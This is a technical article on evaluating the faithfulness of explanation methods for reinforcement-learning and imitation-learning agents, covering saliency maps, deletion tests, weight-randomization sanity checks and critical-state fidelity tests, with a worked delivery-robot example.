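# Evaluating the faithfulness of explanation methods for sequential decision-making agents

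## Agents, explanations and what faithfulness means

A sequential decision-making agent acts repeatedly in an environment, and each action affects what it observes next. Examples include programs that play video games, controllers that move robot arms and language models that call search tools. Most of these agents now run on neural networks, and nobody can read the reasons for a network's choice from its weights. Explanation methods try to fill this gap by assigning importance scores to the pixels of an observation, the moments of a run or the examples in a training set. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on agents that learn from reward alone. An explanation method can always produce scores, so testing is needed to find out whether they are right.

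### Policies, episodes and returns

For example, suppose a delivery robot starts at the foot of a T-shaped corridor. It can reach the junction in four moves forward, enter the left or right arm with a fifth, and reach the end of that arm in three more. One arm ends at a charging dock and the other at a bare wall. A sign at the junction, visible from the whole corridor, is blue when the dock is on the left and red when it is on the right. The robot loses 1 point for each move and gains 20 for reaching the dock. The run ends when it reaches the dock or after 20 moves.

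At every step the robot receives an observation (a camera image and the distances to the nearest walls) and takes one of three actions (forward, left or right). Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on the observation. An episode is a complete run from start to stop, and a rollout is one run of a policy in its environment. The return is the total reward of the episode. A clean trip to the dock has a return of 20 − 8 = 12, while a robot that takes the wrong arm and keeps bumping into the wall until time runs out gets −20. Researchers often reduce later rewards by a discount factor, but the corridor is short enough not to need one.

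A reinforcement learning agent learns its policy by acting, collecting rewards and shifting towards the actions that led to higher returns. Three quantities recur in this work, and Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) give the standard definitions in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The state value V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s under its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better that action is than the policy's average. Suppose the sign is red and the policy goes right at the junction nine times in ten. From there, going right is worth 20 − 4 = 16 and going left is worth −16. So V is 0.9 × 16 − 0.1 × 16 = 12.8, and the advantage of going right is 16 − 12.8 = 3.2.

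Imitation learning starts instead from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of a competent driver's observations and actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning. It splits the recordings into pairs of observation o and action a, then chooses the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a | o) over all pairs, without using rewards. Roboticists use the method widely, including for large general-purpose models that combine camera images with instructions in ordinary language (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*).

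### Three kinds of importance claim

Cheng and colleagues sort most explanation methods for such agents by whether they score features of an observation, states in a trajectory, or items in the training data. Each kind of score amounts to a different claim: that this part of the observation drove the action, that this moment decided the episode, or that this training data shaped the policy. The remaining class covers policies that people can read directly, such as decision trees.

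The three can disagree about the same run. Suppose the robot learned by behaviour cloning from 60 demonstrations, 57 with a blue sign and 3 with a red one. In one run, the sign is red, the robot goes right at the junction, and the return is 12.

At step 3 the robot goes forward because the distance reading ahead is long, and it would still go forward if the sign were a different colour. The same is true at every step except the fifth. Averaged over the episode, the distance readings are therefore the most important part of the observation, and the sign is a distant second.

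Scores for moments look quite different. *CARL* (2025), a method for training language-model agents, defines the criticality of a state as the standard deviation of the outcome when only the action at that state is resampled. Suppose the robot's policy picks a wrong action one time in ten at every step. A wrong turn in the corridor costs one bump against the wall, so the return is 12 or 11 and the standard deviation is 0.3. At the junction the return is 12 or −20, and the standard deviation is 9.6. Step 5, the junction, scores 32 times higher than any other step, and it is the only step where the episode's top-ranked feature does not determine the action. *CARL* also reports a skew for a question-answering agent, tested on 294 states from 70 tasks. Resampling the action made almost no difference to the outcome in over half the states, and a large difference (a standard deviation above 0.4)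 in about a tenth.

The training data gives a third ordering. Only the three red-sign demonstrations contain a right turn, so they matter a great deal. The junction frames in the other 57 are nearly interchangeable, so removing those from any one demonstration leaves the policy unchanged, even though the junction was the decisive moment in that recording too. Corridor frames rank near the bottom as moments, but a policy trained without any of them has no example of driving forward and never reaches the junction.

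The three rankings do not contradict each other, because the first concerns the probability of one action, the second the return of one episode and the third the policy that training produces. A test that supports one ranking does not show whether the other two are correct. Even a score on observation features needs a stated target. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) treats an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions as separate things to explain, and Saulières sorts methods by whether they address a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action.

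### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for the distinction between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. For an agent, the reasoning process means what its behaviour depends on. Suppose a cleaning trolley stood near the junction during the three red-sign demonstrations. Behaviour cloning may then yield a policy that turns right when the trolley is in view. For that policy, a heat map highlighting the red sign would convince almost anyone but would be unfaithful, because the turn depends on the trolley.

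Testing whether an explanation makes its users better at their jobs also doesn't show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the plausible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

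There is evidence of the same gap in agents. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, studied agents that follow written instructions to move through photographed buildings. They compared the words that human annotators marked as the reason for each step with the words chosen by integrated gradients, a method that scores a word by adding up the network's sensitivity to it along a path from an empty instruction to the real one. For one agent, in buildings it had trained on, erasing the human-marked words changed 34.8% of decisions, compared with 45.4% when the same number of words chosen by integrated gradients were erased. The human-marked words were therefore a worse guide to this agent's decisions, although keeping only those words still preserved almost 64% of them.

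Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation has to approximate the process it describes, or it would be as unreadable as the network, and an approximation loses information. The explanation must therefore differ from the process on some inputs, and a determined critic will find one. If a single counterexample is enough to reject a method, every method fails, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given region of inputs. A heat map might be reliable in the robot's corridor but not at the junction. They did not supply a scale for degrees of faithfulness and left that to the field as an open challenge.

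In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define an attribution (a set of importance scores) as faithful only with respect to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. The attribution must meet two conditions. The first is agreement, |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in the model's output under an intervention and Δ̂ is the change predicted from the scores alone, before anyone runs the altered input. The second is validity, which requires that the model's training covered, or explicitly prepared it for, the kind of altered input that the intervention creates.

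In the robot example, the log-odds of going right over left are ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, when the sign is red. Suppose the policy splits evenly when the sign is painted grey, so that the log-odds fall to 0. If the sign's importance score predicted a fall of 2.0, it is off by 0.2, which makes it faithful at a tolerance of 0.3 and unfaithful at 0.1. The second condition is harder to meet because no demonstration contains a grey sign, so the even split may only be what this network happens to do with an unfamiliar picture. Swapping red for blue would produce a familiar kind of image, but it would measure the effect of the sign's colour rather than its presence. Madsen and colleagues, writing about language models, meet the condition by training the models on text with masked words. An agent's designer would have to do something similar by training the agent on partly blanked observations.

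Naming the interventions also removes an ambiguity in the scores. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out that an explanation can be judged accurate only if it makes a definite claim, which a set of highlighted features does not do on its own. Highlighting can mean that the decision depends on these features, or that they are enough to produce it. The paper proves that any two of three widely used criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

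In the corridor example, two tests of faithfulness can easily disagree about which explanation is better. Suppose identical red signs hang on both walls of the junction. The policy goes right with probability 0.9 when the distance readings show an opening and at least one red sign is in view, 0.6 when it has a red sign but no readings, and 0.5 when it has the readings but no sign. One explanation attributes the right turn to the readings, and another attributes it to the left-hand sign. The first test removes the named item. Removing the readings lowers the probability by 0.3, while removing the left-hand sign doesn't change it, so this test favors the readings. The second test keeps only the named item. The probability is then 0.5 with the readings and 0.6 with the sign, so this test favors the sign. Both tests work correctly, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice between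 such criteria has to depend on what someone will use the explanation for. Their analysis covers fixed prediction models, and evaluating explanations of agents involves even more choices.

### Why agents are harder to test than classifiers

An agent's actions affect what it observes later, whereas an image classifier's answer to one test picture has no effect on the next picture. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, made this difference central to the theory of imitation, since it violates the usual statistical assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution. It also makes naive tests unreliable. If the sign is hidden at step 5 and the robot then goes left, everything it observes from step 6 onwards is different, so its later actions reflect both the missing sign and the unfamiliar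 arm. Memory adds another complication. Chen and colleagues found that erasing a word such as "living" at the second step of a route may have no effect, because the agent already took it in at the first. They therefore erased the word from the start and forced the agent along its original path, so that its views stayed the same.

Small errors also grow, because one early mistake can put a cloned policy among observations that no demonstration covers, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on the demonstrator's own observations, the chance of a mistake over T steps is about Tε. That mistake can lead to as many as T mistakes, so the expected total can reach T²ε, as Ross and colleagues report, compared with Tε if mistakes stayed isolated. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

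Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous actions, such as motor commands, the error of simple, smooth policies can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial, and the right training loss can sometimes remove it. More elaborate policies or more varied demonstrations can also reduce the growth when actions are continuous.

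These are worst cases, but experiments also show that error per step can be a poor guide to success. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Policies that executed several predicted actions in a row succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for policies that acted one step at a time. In several tasks, the two kinds of policy predicted the demonstrator's held-out actions about equally well but differed widely in success. An explanation could therefore account for each action to within a small error and still miss most of the differences in return.

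The return has other problems as a measure of faithfulness. *From Features to Actions* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's correctness or failure is a property of the whole trajectory, not of any one decision. A classifier's output can be judged immediately, but the robot gets one number after eight steps, and quite different sequences of actions can earn it. If hiding a feature causes one bump in the corridor, the action changes but the return hardly does. The return can also fail to show that the policy depends on a feature at all. On a blue-sign day, a robot that cannot see the sign may well go left anyway, because 57 of its 60 demonstrations did, and collect its usual 12 points. When the policy or the environment is random, a single return is weak evidence, so each comparison takes many rollouts.

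Finally, one has to choose which output to look at. Value-based agents such as the deep Q-network, a standard design for video games, compute an action value for every action and take the action with the highest. Each value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. Suppose a lamp in the corridor lights up on days when every episode ends with a 10-point bonus, whatever the robot did. When the lamp is on, V and every Q are 10 points higher, but the advantages are unchanged. Blanking out the lamp makes the network's outputs drop sharply, even though the lamp doesn't affect where the robot goes. *Explain Your Move* (2019) concluded that a map explaining one action should ignore changes that improve all actions equally.

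Asking which heat map is more faithful makes sense only once the quantity it should be faithful to is specified. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) scored heat maps for four game-playing agents twice, once against the action value and once against the advantage. The method from *Explain Your Move* did best on the advantage, while plain occlusion, which covers patches of the screen and records the change in output, did best on the value of the state. The on-screen score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, and the other methods regularly highlighted it, but none of the *Explain Your Move* maps that Huber and colleagues inspected did. The rankings also changed with the way they blanked out pixels, so they are not conclusive.

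### Testing without knowing the true reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judges from tests of faithfulness because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to grade against, except in environments built with a known answer. Elsewhere, testers have to work out what should happen if the explanation is faithful, then check whether it does. For example, if the sign caused the turn, hiding the sign should change the turn. If three demonstrations taught the robot to go right, a robot retrained without them should stop going right.

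Each such derivation depends on further assumptions, and a prediction may fail because one of them is false rather than because the explanation is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that erasing the top-ranked part of an input to test an explanation assumes that the parts contribute independently. That assumption is false in the corridor with two signs. The policy relies on red signs, so an explanation that scores both of them highly is right, but hiding the left-hand one leaves the probability of going right at 0.9. A wrong explanation can also produce a correct prediction. If the policy actually turns in response to the trolley, a grey patch over the sign may still be unfamiliar enough to the network to change its action, and an explanation that credits the sign would then pass the test.

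## Testing input attributions without changing the agent

A saliency map is a heat map that gives every pixel or other input in one observation an importance score. It is the most common explanation for agents that take images as input. It is also the easiest to test, because the tester leaves the trained policy fixed and only changes its inputs or scrambles a copy of it. It makes sense to start with the quickest test, since a map that fails it needs no further testing.

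### How gradients and perturbations produce a map

A gradient method starts from one output of the network, f(x), such as the probability of the action the agent chose. The score of input i is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. One backward pass gives the scores of all inputs. The derivative can be close to zero even for an input that matters a lot, because the output may have levelled off. Integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the value of the input, are meant to correct this.

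Perturbation methods change a piece of the input, run the network again and record how far the output moves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, built such maps for agents that play Atari video games. To score position (i, j) in a frame I, they blurred the frame around that point:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a mask that peaks at (i, j) and fades to 0 further away, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score is half the squared distance between the network's outputs for the two frames:

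S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π lists the logits, the raw action scores that the network converts into probabilities. If blurring the ball moves the logits of two actions from (2.0, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.9), the ball scores ½ × (0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.4. The agents also estimated the state value V, and the same formula with V in place of π gave a second map. Scoring every fifth pixel in each direction kept the cost to about 256 extra runs of the network for an 80 × 80 frame.

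People can easily read strategies into such maps. One of these agents beat the built-in Pong opponent with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the agent lined up that shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this predictable opponent. That may well be right, but the inference depends on the map being faithful and on people reading it correctly, and these need separate tests.

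### Scrambling the network's weights

If a trained network's saliency map looks the same as that of a network with random weights, the map cannot reflect what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the network's weights with random values one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, until no learned weights remained. After each replacement, they recomputed the map and compared it with the original, using the rank correlation of the pixel scores and two measures of visual similarity.

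Plain gradient maps changed when the network was scrambled, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however much of the network was scrambled. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been scrambled, and the rank correlation of absolute scores also indicated that the maps were still similar. When the signs of the scores were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost immediately. Whether these two methods pass therefore depends on whether the sign is part of the explanation, which a tester should decide before looking at the results.

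Huber and colleagues applied the test to agents, using five perturbation methods and 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. They first checked their similarity measures on pairs of random maps, which scored below 0.04 on average. Most methods passed, but the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues did not. Its maps changed little after the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the most direct effect on the action. The fault was in the method's scoring formula. Using black circles instead of the blur made hardly any difference, while scoring only the change in the chosen action, rather than the changes in all actions together, largely fixed the problem.

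LIME, a method that scores whole segments of an image, did poorly on one similarity measure that compares edges, but this was a false alarm. Huber and colleagues attributed the result to the borders between segments, which are the same in every LIME map of a given frame.

A pass means only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and a failure can be specific to the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation also passed on these images, so the test gave no reason to prefer plain gradients. The task seems likely to confound the test in games such as Pong too, where a few bright shapes move over an empty background and almost any map will highlight them.

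### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test ranks the pixels by importance score, replaces them a few at a time from the top, and plots the output after each step. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, made the area under this curve a standard score for image classifiers. A good ranking makes the probability of the original answer drop early, so a small area is good. Their insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so there a large area is good. If p(tᵢ) is the output after replacing a fraction tᵢ of the input, the area is

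AUC = Σᵢ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) × (p(tᵢ₋₁) + p(tᵢ)) / 2

Suppose the delivery robot is at the junction and turns right with probability 0.9. The tester divides the robot's camera image into four equal parts and paints them grey one by one, first in the order the attribution map gives and then in random orders.

| Share of image replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the map | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.475 |
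| Random order, average | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.650 |

The first area is 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.35) = 0.475. The map beats the random order by 0.175, and this difference is more informative than the area itself. Even a ranking that brought the probability down to 0.30 at the first step would score 0.375, because the robot still turns right 30% of the time when it sees nothing. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier stops recognizing the bird. That interpretation suits curves that run from about 1 to about 0, but the curves for an agent's outputs often don't.

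Areas under the curve are rarely comparable across papers. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first, so a large area under its deletion curve counts as good. It also stops deleting at 90%.

### Why action choice and state value need different maps

Huber and colleagues ran insertion tests on the same four games, restoring 84 of 7,056 pixels at each step. They left out deletion because they considered it too similar to the way perturbation maps are made. They calculated the advantage as Q minus its average over all actions.

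The lamp in the corridor raises every action value by 10 points without changing any advantage. Plain occlusion scores a patch by how much Q for the chosen action drops when the patch is hidden, so the lamp scores 10. It would score 0 if the map measured the drop in advantage instead, so one map cannot be correct for both Q and the advantage.

SARFA, the method from *Explain Your Move*, first converts the action values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives the same result when every value shifts by the same amount. It then computes

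S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

where Δp is the drop in the chosen action's probability. K is close to 1 when the change leaves the balance among the other actions alone and shrinks as it disturbs that balance. Covering the lamp gives Δp = 0, so the lamp scores nothing. For the question "why right rather than left?" that is the correct answer, but for "why does the agent expect a high return?" it is the wrong one.

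Huber and colleagues found that no method did well on both outputs with both black and random-noise replacement pixels. Occlusion and SARFA did well when the test and their own perturbations both used black. When the test used noise, randomly generated maps beat every method on the advantage in two games. The researchers then switched occlusion to grey patches and SARFA to blurring. This improved the scores when the test used noise, but lowered them to about the level of random maps when it used black. They had tuned the methods on the insertion score itself, trying 4,918 combinations of settings, so the results favour the methods.

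### What deletion tests have found on agents

Two other early benchmarks come from 2023 and 2024. Their rankings of methods are now mainly history, but the designs are still instructive. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, defined four measures and averaged each over every possible number of altered features:

| Measure | Change to the state | What it records | Good score |
|---|---|---|---|
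| AIM | Set the top-ranked features to zero | How often the action stays the same | Low |
| AUM | Set the bottom-ranked features to zero | How often the action stays the same | High |
| PGI | Add slight noise to the top-ranked features | Average change in the output | High |
| PGU | Add slight noise to the bottom-ranked features | Average change in the output | Low |

They compared seven methods in four games whose states are lists of numbers, and five of the methods in two games with images. On Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, their own method TabularSHAP came first on both zeroing measures (0.134 and 0.960) but sixth and fifth of seven on the noise measures. This is probably because zero in this game means a cart at the centre, at rest, with the pole upright, which is a highly informative state rather than a "missing" one. In Flappy Bird, six of the seven methods had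 a higher AIM than AUM, so zeroing the features they ranked as important preserved the action more often than zeroing the unimportant ones. TabularSHAP was the exception, but it explains a set of decision trees that imitate the policy, not the policy's own network.

In their navigation benchmark, Chen and colleagues ran both the erasure test and its reverse, which keeps only the top-ranked words. In unfamiliar buildings, erasing the four words that integrated gradients ranked highest changed 48.1% of one agent's decisions, compared with 28.7% for the four words with the largest attention weights (the weights the network uses to combine words). Keeping only the top four words changed 31.1% of decisions for integrated gradients and 47.0% for attention weights, so integrated gradients did better on both tests. With longer instructions, the erasure figures rose to 73.4% for integrated gradients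 and 47.2% for attention weights, but the test removed 23% of the words instead of 13%. For a second agent, the two tests gave slightly different results on the longer instructions. Gradient × input did better when the top words were erased, and integrated gradients did better when only those words remained.

More recent work shows that attribution methods can score about the same on a deletion test yet credit different kinds of information. Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, studied neural networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time, under limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery time windows. The study covered six solver variants, each planning for 50 customers. Perturbing only the stop that plain gradients ranked highest changed the solver's next choice in 46% to 52% of steps. Averaged over the six variants, plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT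 were within 0.02 of each other on this measure. But for one network, plain gradients put about 60% of the importance on capacity and demand, while integrated gradients put its largest share, more than 40%, on time windows.

Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can explain a decision differently, but the test may be too coarse to show which attribution is more faithful. It perturbs whole stops, while the attributions disagree about which facts about the stops matter. An explanation that credits a customer's demand and one that credits the same customer's time window will therefore pass or fail together. Separating them would require changing the demand without changing the time window. Afifi's search for small changes that alter the decision does edit single quantities in this way, but it does not compare the three methods.

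Afifi also repeated the deletion test on copies of the solvers with random weights. For a plain attention network, perturbing the top stop changed 47% of choices with trained weights and 27% with random ones, a ratio of about 1.7. Two graph-based networks had ratios of about 4.2 and 3.5. Afifi infers that part of the attention network's saliency comes from its architecture rather than from learning. But the perturbation lowered the log-probability of the chosen stop by 6.18 in the trained attention network and by only 0.01 in the random one. The random network may give the stops nearly equal probabilities, in which case any disturbance could change its choice. Perturbing a randomly chosen stop would help to decide between these explanations, but the study used the random-weight network as its negative control instead.

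All these tests cover one decision at a time. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measured whether the whole task succeeds. Their robot-arm policy receives two camera views, its own joint state and a written instruction. They divided each of 30 simulated tasks into three to six phases and treated each input in each phase as one item, giving 12 to 24 items per task. They then replaced the top-ranked items and re-ran the policy from the same starting state, so that later observations reflected the altered actions. Their deletion score measures lost success, so a higher score is better. Ranking items by their effect on success scored 0.810, ranking them by the immediate change in the action scored 0.670, and ranking them at random scored 0.278.

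This is good evidence that the inputs that most affect the next action are not always the ones that determine whether the task succeeds. The size of the gap is less certain, because Kim and Park built the winning ranking with the same replacement values and success measure that the test uses. The agent rarely completed a task when only the top one to five items were kept, under any ranking, and the best insertion score was 0.104.

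### Changing objects in the game

People usually use saliency maps to make claims about objects rather than pixels, such as that the agent aims at the gap in the wall or watches the nearest enemy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about agents. Forty of them proposed an explanation of behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. To make such claims testable, they recommend a fixed form: these objects are salient, therefore the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour. They then tested three hypotheses, each with three kinds of saliency map, by changing the objects in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter set the game's internal state and draws the screen to match.

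In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel at one side of the wall. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims at it. If so, they should also highlight a tunnel in another place. When Atrey and colleagues moved the whole brick pattern sideways, the tunnel's saliency weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle did not restore the original saliency pattern either, so location affected saliency at least as much as the tunnel did.

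Their second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. They froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers, and averaged 50 runs of each. The agent's rewards differed between these conditions, and it played worse when the score was random or repeatedly reset. The saliency of the score hardly changed, and differences in saliency correlated only weakly with differences in reward, at 0.04 to 0.27. The saliency maps correctly showed that the score affected this agent, but not when changing the score would make the agent play worse.

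The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. It failed before any intervention, because distance and saliency showed no consistent relation in 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Moving the enemies also had no detectable effect.

These were small networks from 2019. Huber and colleagues point out that a failed hypothesis may mean either that the map is unfaithful or that the person misread a faithful one. The tunnel could have been important to the agent only in that one position, in which case the original map was correct and only the generalisation was wrong.

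*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) reduces this ambiguity by comparing agents. The study added up the saliency of each object in Breakout for ten agents from each of four learning algorithms. About 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for two kinds of deep Q-network, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. Three other saliency methods showed the same difference. If the maps are faithful, changing the bricks should hurt the Q-networks more. When the bricks were recoloured, the Q-networks lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents performed about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The result supports a claim about how much different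 agents rely on the bricks, but not the saliency score of any single pixel.

### Inputs the agent never met

The main objection to deletion is that it creates inputs unlike anything in the agent's training, such as the grey patch over the robot's sign. Atrey and colleagues call such edits distortions because no state of the game could produce the resulting picture. The network's response to it may therefore be arbitrary. Huber and colleagues saw signs of this when their agents sometimes gave a completely blanked or scrambled screen a higher value than the real one, which makes an insertion curve end lower than it starts. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that insertion has the same problem, since a classifier may label an oval region restored on a plain background as a balloon.

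One remedy is to fill the gap with something more plausible. Black works fairly well in many Atari games because it resembles the background, so the object disappears. *What Pixels Are Enough?* also uses noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. Chen and colleagues cut out the chosen words in one version of their test, replaced them with a placeholder token in another, and averaged the two. But a plausible filling can preserve the information it was meant to remove. Petsiuk and colleagues rejected blurring for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

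It helps to try several replacements when nobody knows which is right. Kim and Park computed their rankings with average images, grey, blur and noise. The correlations between the rankings were 0.73 to 0.82, and the top three items overlapped by 86% to 93%. The most important items therefore depend little on the choice of replacement, but the exact order is less certain. The rankings could still share an error, because all four replacements may produce inputs unlike those the policy was trained on.

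Editing the simulator's state avoids impossible frames because the game itself draws the new frame. This requires a simulator that exposes its state, and an edit can change more than intended. For example, moving the player to isolate the effect of one enemy also changes the player's distance to all the others. The new frame can also be unfamiliar to the agent, since normal play never produces some frames that the game can draw, such as one where the score drops to zero mid-game. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated edits would work poorly on agents with memory, which carry traces of earlier frames. A differentiable Atari console also supplies a known correct answer to test against. Remove-and-retrain avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs by training new agents on the altered inputs, but these are no longer the agent that the map explained.

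For a deployed agent without such a simulator, an easy safeguard is to also replace randomly placed regions of the same size and shape as the highlighted ones. If replacing the random regions changes the action just as often, the patch itself is a more likely cause than the content it covers. Scattered random pixels are a weaker control for a map that highlights solid blocks, because specks and solid patches disturb an image network in different ways.

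## Testing which moments of an episode decided the outcome

A saliency map explains one action, but that action may not have affected the episode's outcome. Other methods rank the moments of an episode by their effect on the return. To test such a ranking, researchers usually override the agent's actions at the top-ranked moments and measure how much the return changes.

### Three ways to score a time step

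The simplest scores come from action values. If the best action in a state is worth much more than the worst, the choice there matters. For the delivery robot, this spread is 32 points at the junction but only 1 in the corridor. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, use the variance of the action values when every action is equally likely:

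SI(s) = Varₐ[Q(s, a)]

This is how much of the variance in the return comes from the choice of action at s. In a maze where cliffs fill the middle column except for one cell, the score peaks at that cell. In Breakout, it is high while the paddle still has to move to reach the ball and low once a hit is certain. These results are plausible, but they depend on the agent's value estimates being right.

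When a policy doesn't provide action values, two methods instead use the spread of its choices to identify critical states, but they apply opposite criteria. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) treats a state as critical when the policy strongly prefers a few actions. *DiVeR* (2026), a method for robot policies that combine vision and language, samples several candidate actions and treats a state as critical when they differ widely. If a robot always turns right at a red sign, the junction is critical under the first rule but not the second. Neither rule measures the consequences of the choice, since a policy can divide its choices between two equally good actions.

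*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) needs only recorded episodes and their final rewards. It fits a model that predicts the reward from the sequence of states and actions. A recurrent network encodes each step, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have similar outputs, relates steps within and across episodes. A linear layer then takes a weighted sum of the results for each step, and the weights are the importance scores. In the version that Guo and colleagues tested for fidelity, the weights were the same for all episodes, so step 40 got the same score in every Pong game. Fixed weights would suit the corridor, where the junction always comes at step 5, but not Pong, where a decisive shot can come at any time.

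A step that predicts the outcome may also have had no part in causing it. Once the robot is in the wrong arm, its observations at step 6 predict the result as well as the turn itself does. Early causes, on the other hand, are hard to detect. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) estimates how many steps before the end a step can lie and still be identified from outcomes alone:

H ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

In this formula, n is the number of episodes, Δ² is the strength of the step's effect, and η is the rate at which that effect fades with each later step. With n = 1,000, Δ² = 9 and η = 0.7, H is about 26 steps. In a simulation, attribution accuracy fell to chance at or before that distance. Doubling the number of episodes adds only two steps to H. EDGE also uses the states in between, which may let it detect effects over longer distances.

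Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, intervened on the agent instead. They froze its policy and trained a second network, the mask, which outputs 0 or 1 at every step. On a 0 the agent acts as usual, and on a 1 a random different action replaces its choice. Training minimises

|η(π) − η(π̄)|

where η(π̄) is the expected return of the original agent and η(π) that of the masked one. (This η has nothing to do with the one above.) A mask that never intervened would achieve a perfect zero, so an extra term with weight w rewards it for randomising more steps. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask leaves the action alone. In Pong, importance is low while the ball flies towards the opponent and high as it approaches the agent's own paddle.

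Over ten games, masking changed the return by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most. But in five of the games, the mask got no reward for randomising steps (w was zero). In CartPole, one of those five, the return changed by 0.00%, but a mask that randomised hardly any steps would also produce that result. The share of steps randomised should therefore always be reported with the change in return.

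### The fidelity test step by step

Guo and colleagues introduced the test that most later work uses. In the version from Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, a follow-up by much of the StateMask team, it goes as follows:

1. Run the agent for one episode of L steps, and record its actions and return.
2. Score every step with the explanation method.
3. Slide a window of l steps along the episode and find the position with the highest average importance.
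4. Restart the episode and replay the recorded actions up to the start of the window.
5. Take random actions for the l steps of the window.
6. Hand control back to the agent until the episode ends, and record the new return.
7. Repeat this for many episodes (500 in these studies) and average the size of the change in return. This average is d.

The score is

log(d/d_max) − log(l/L)

where d_max is the largest change in return that the task allows. The first term rewards a large change and the second penalises a long window.

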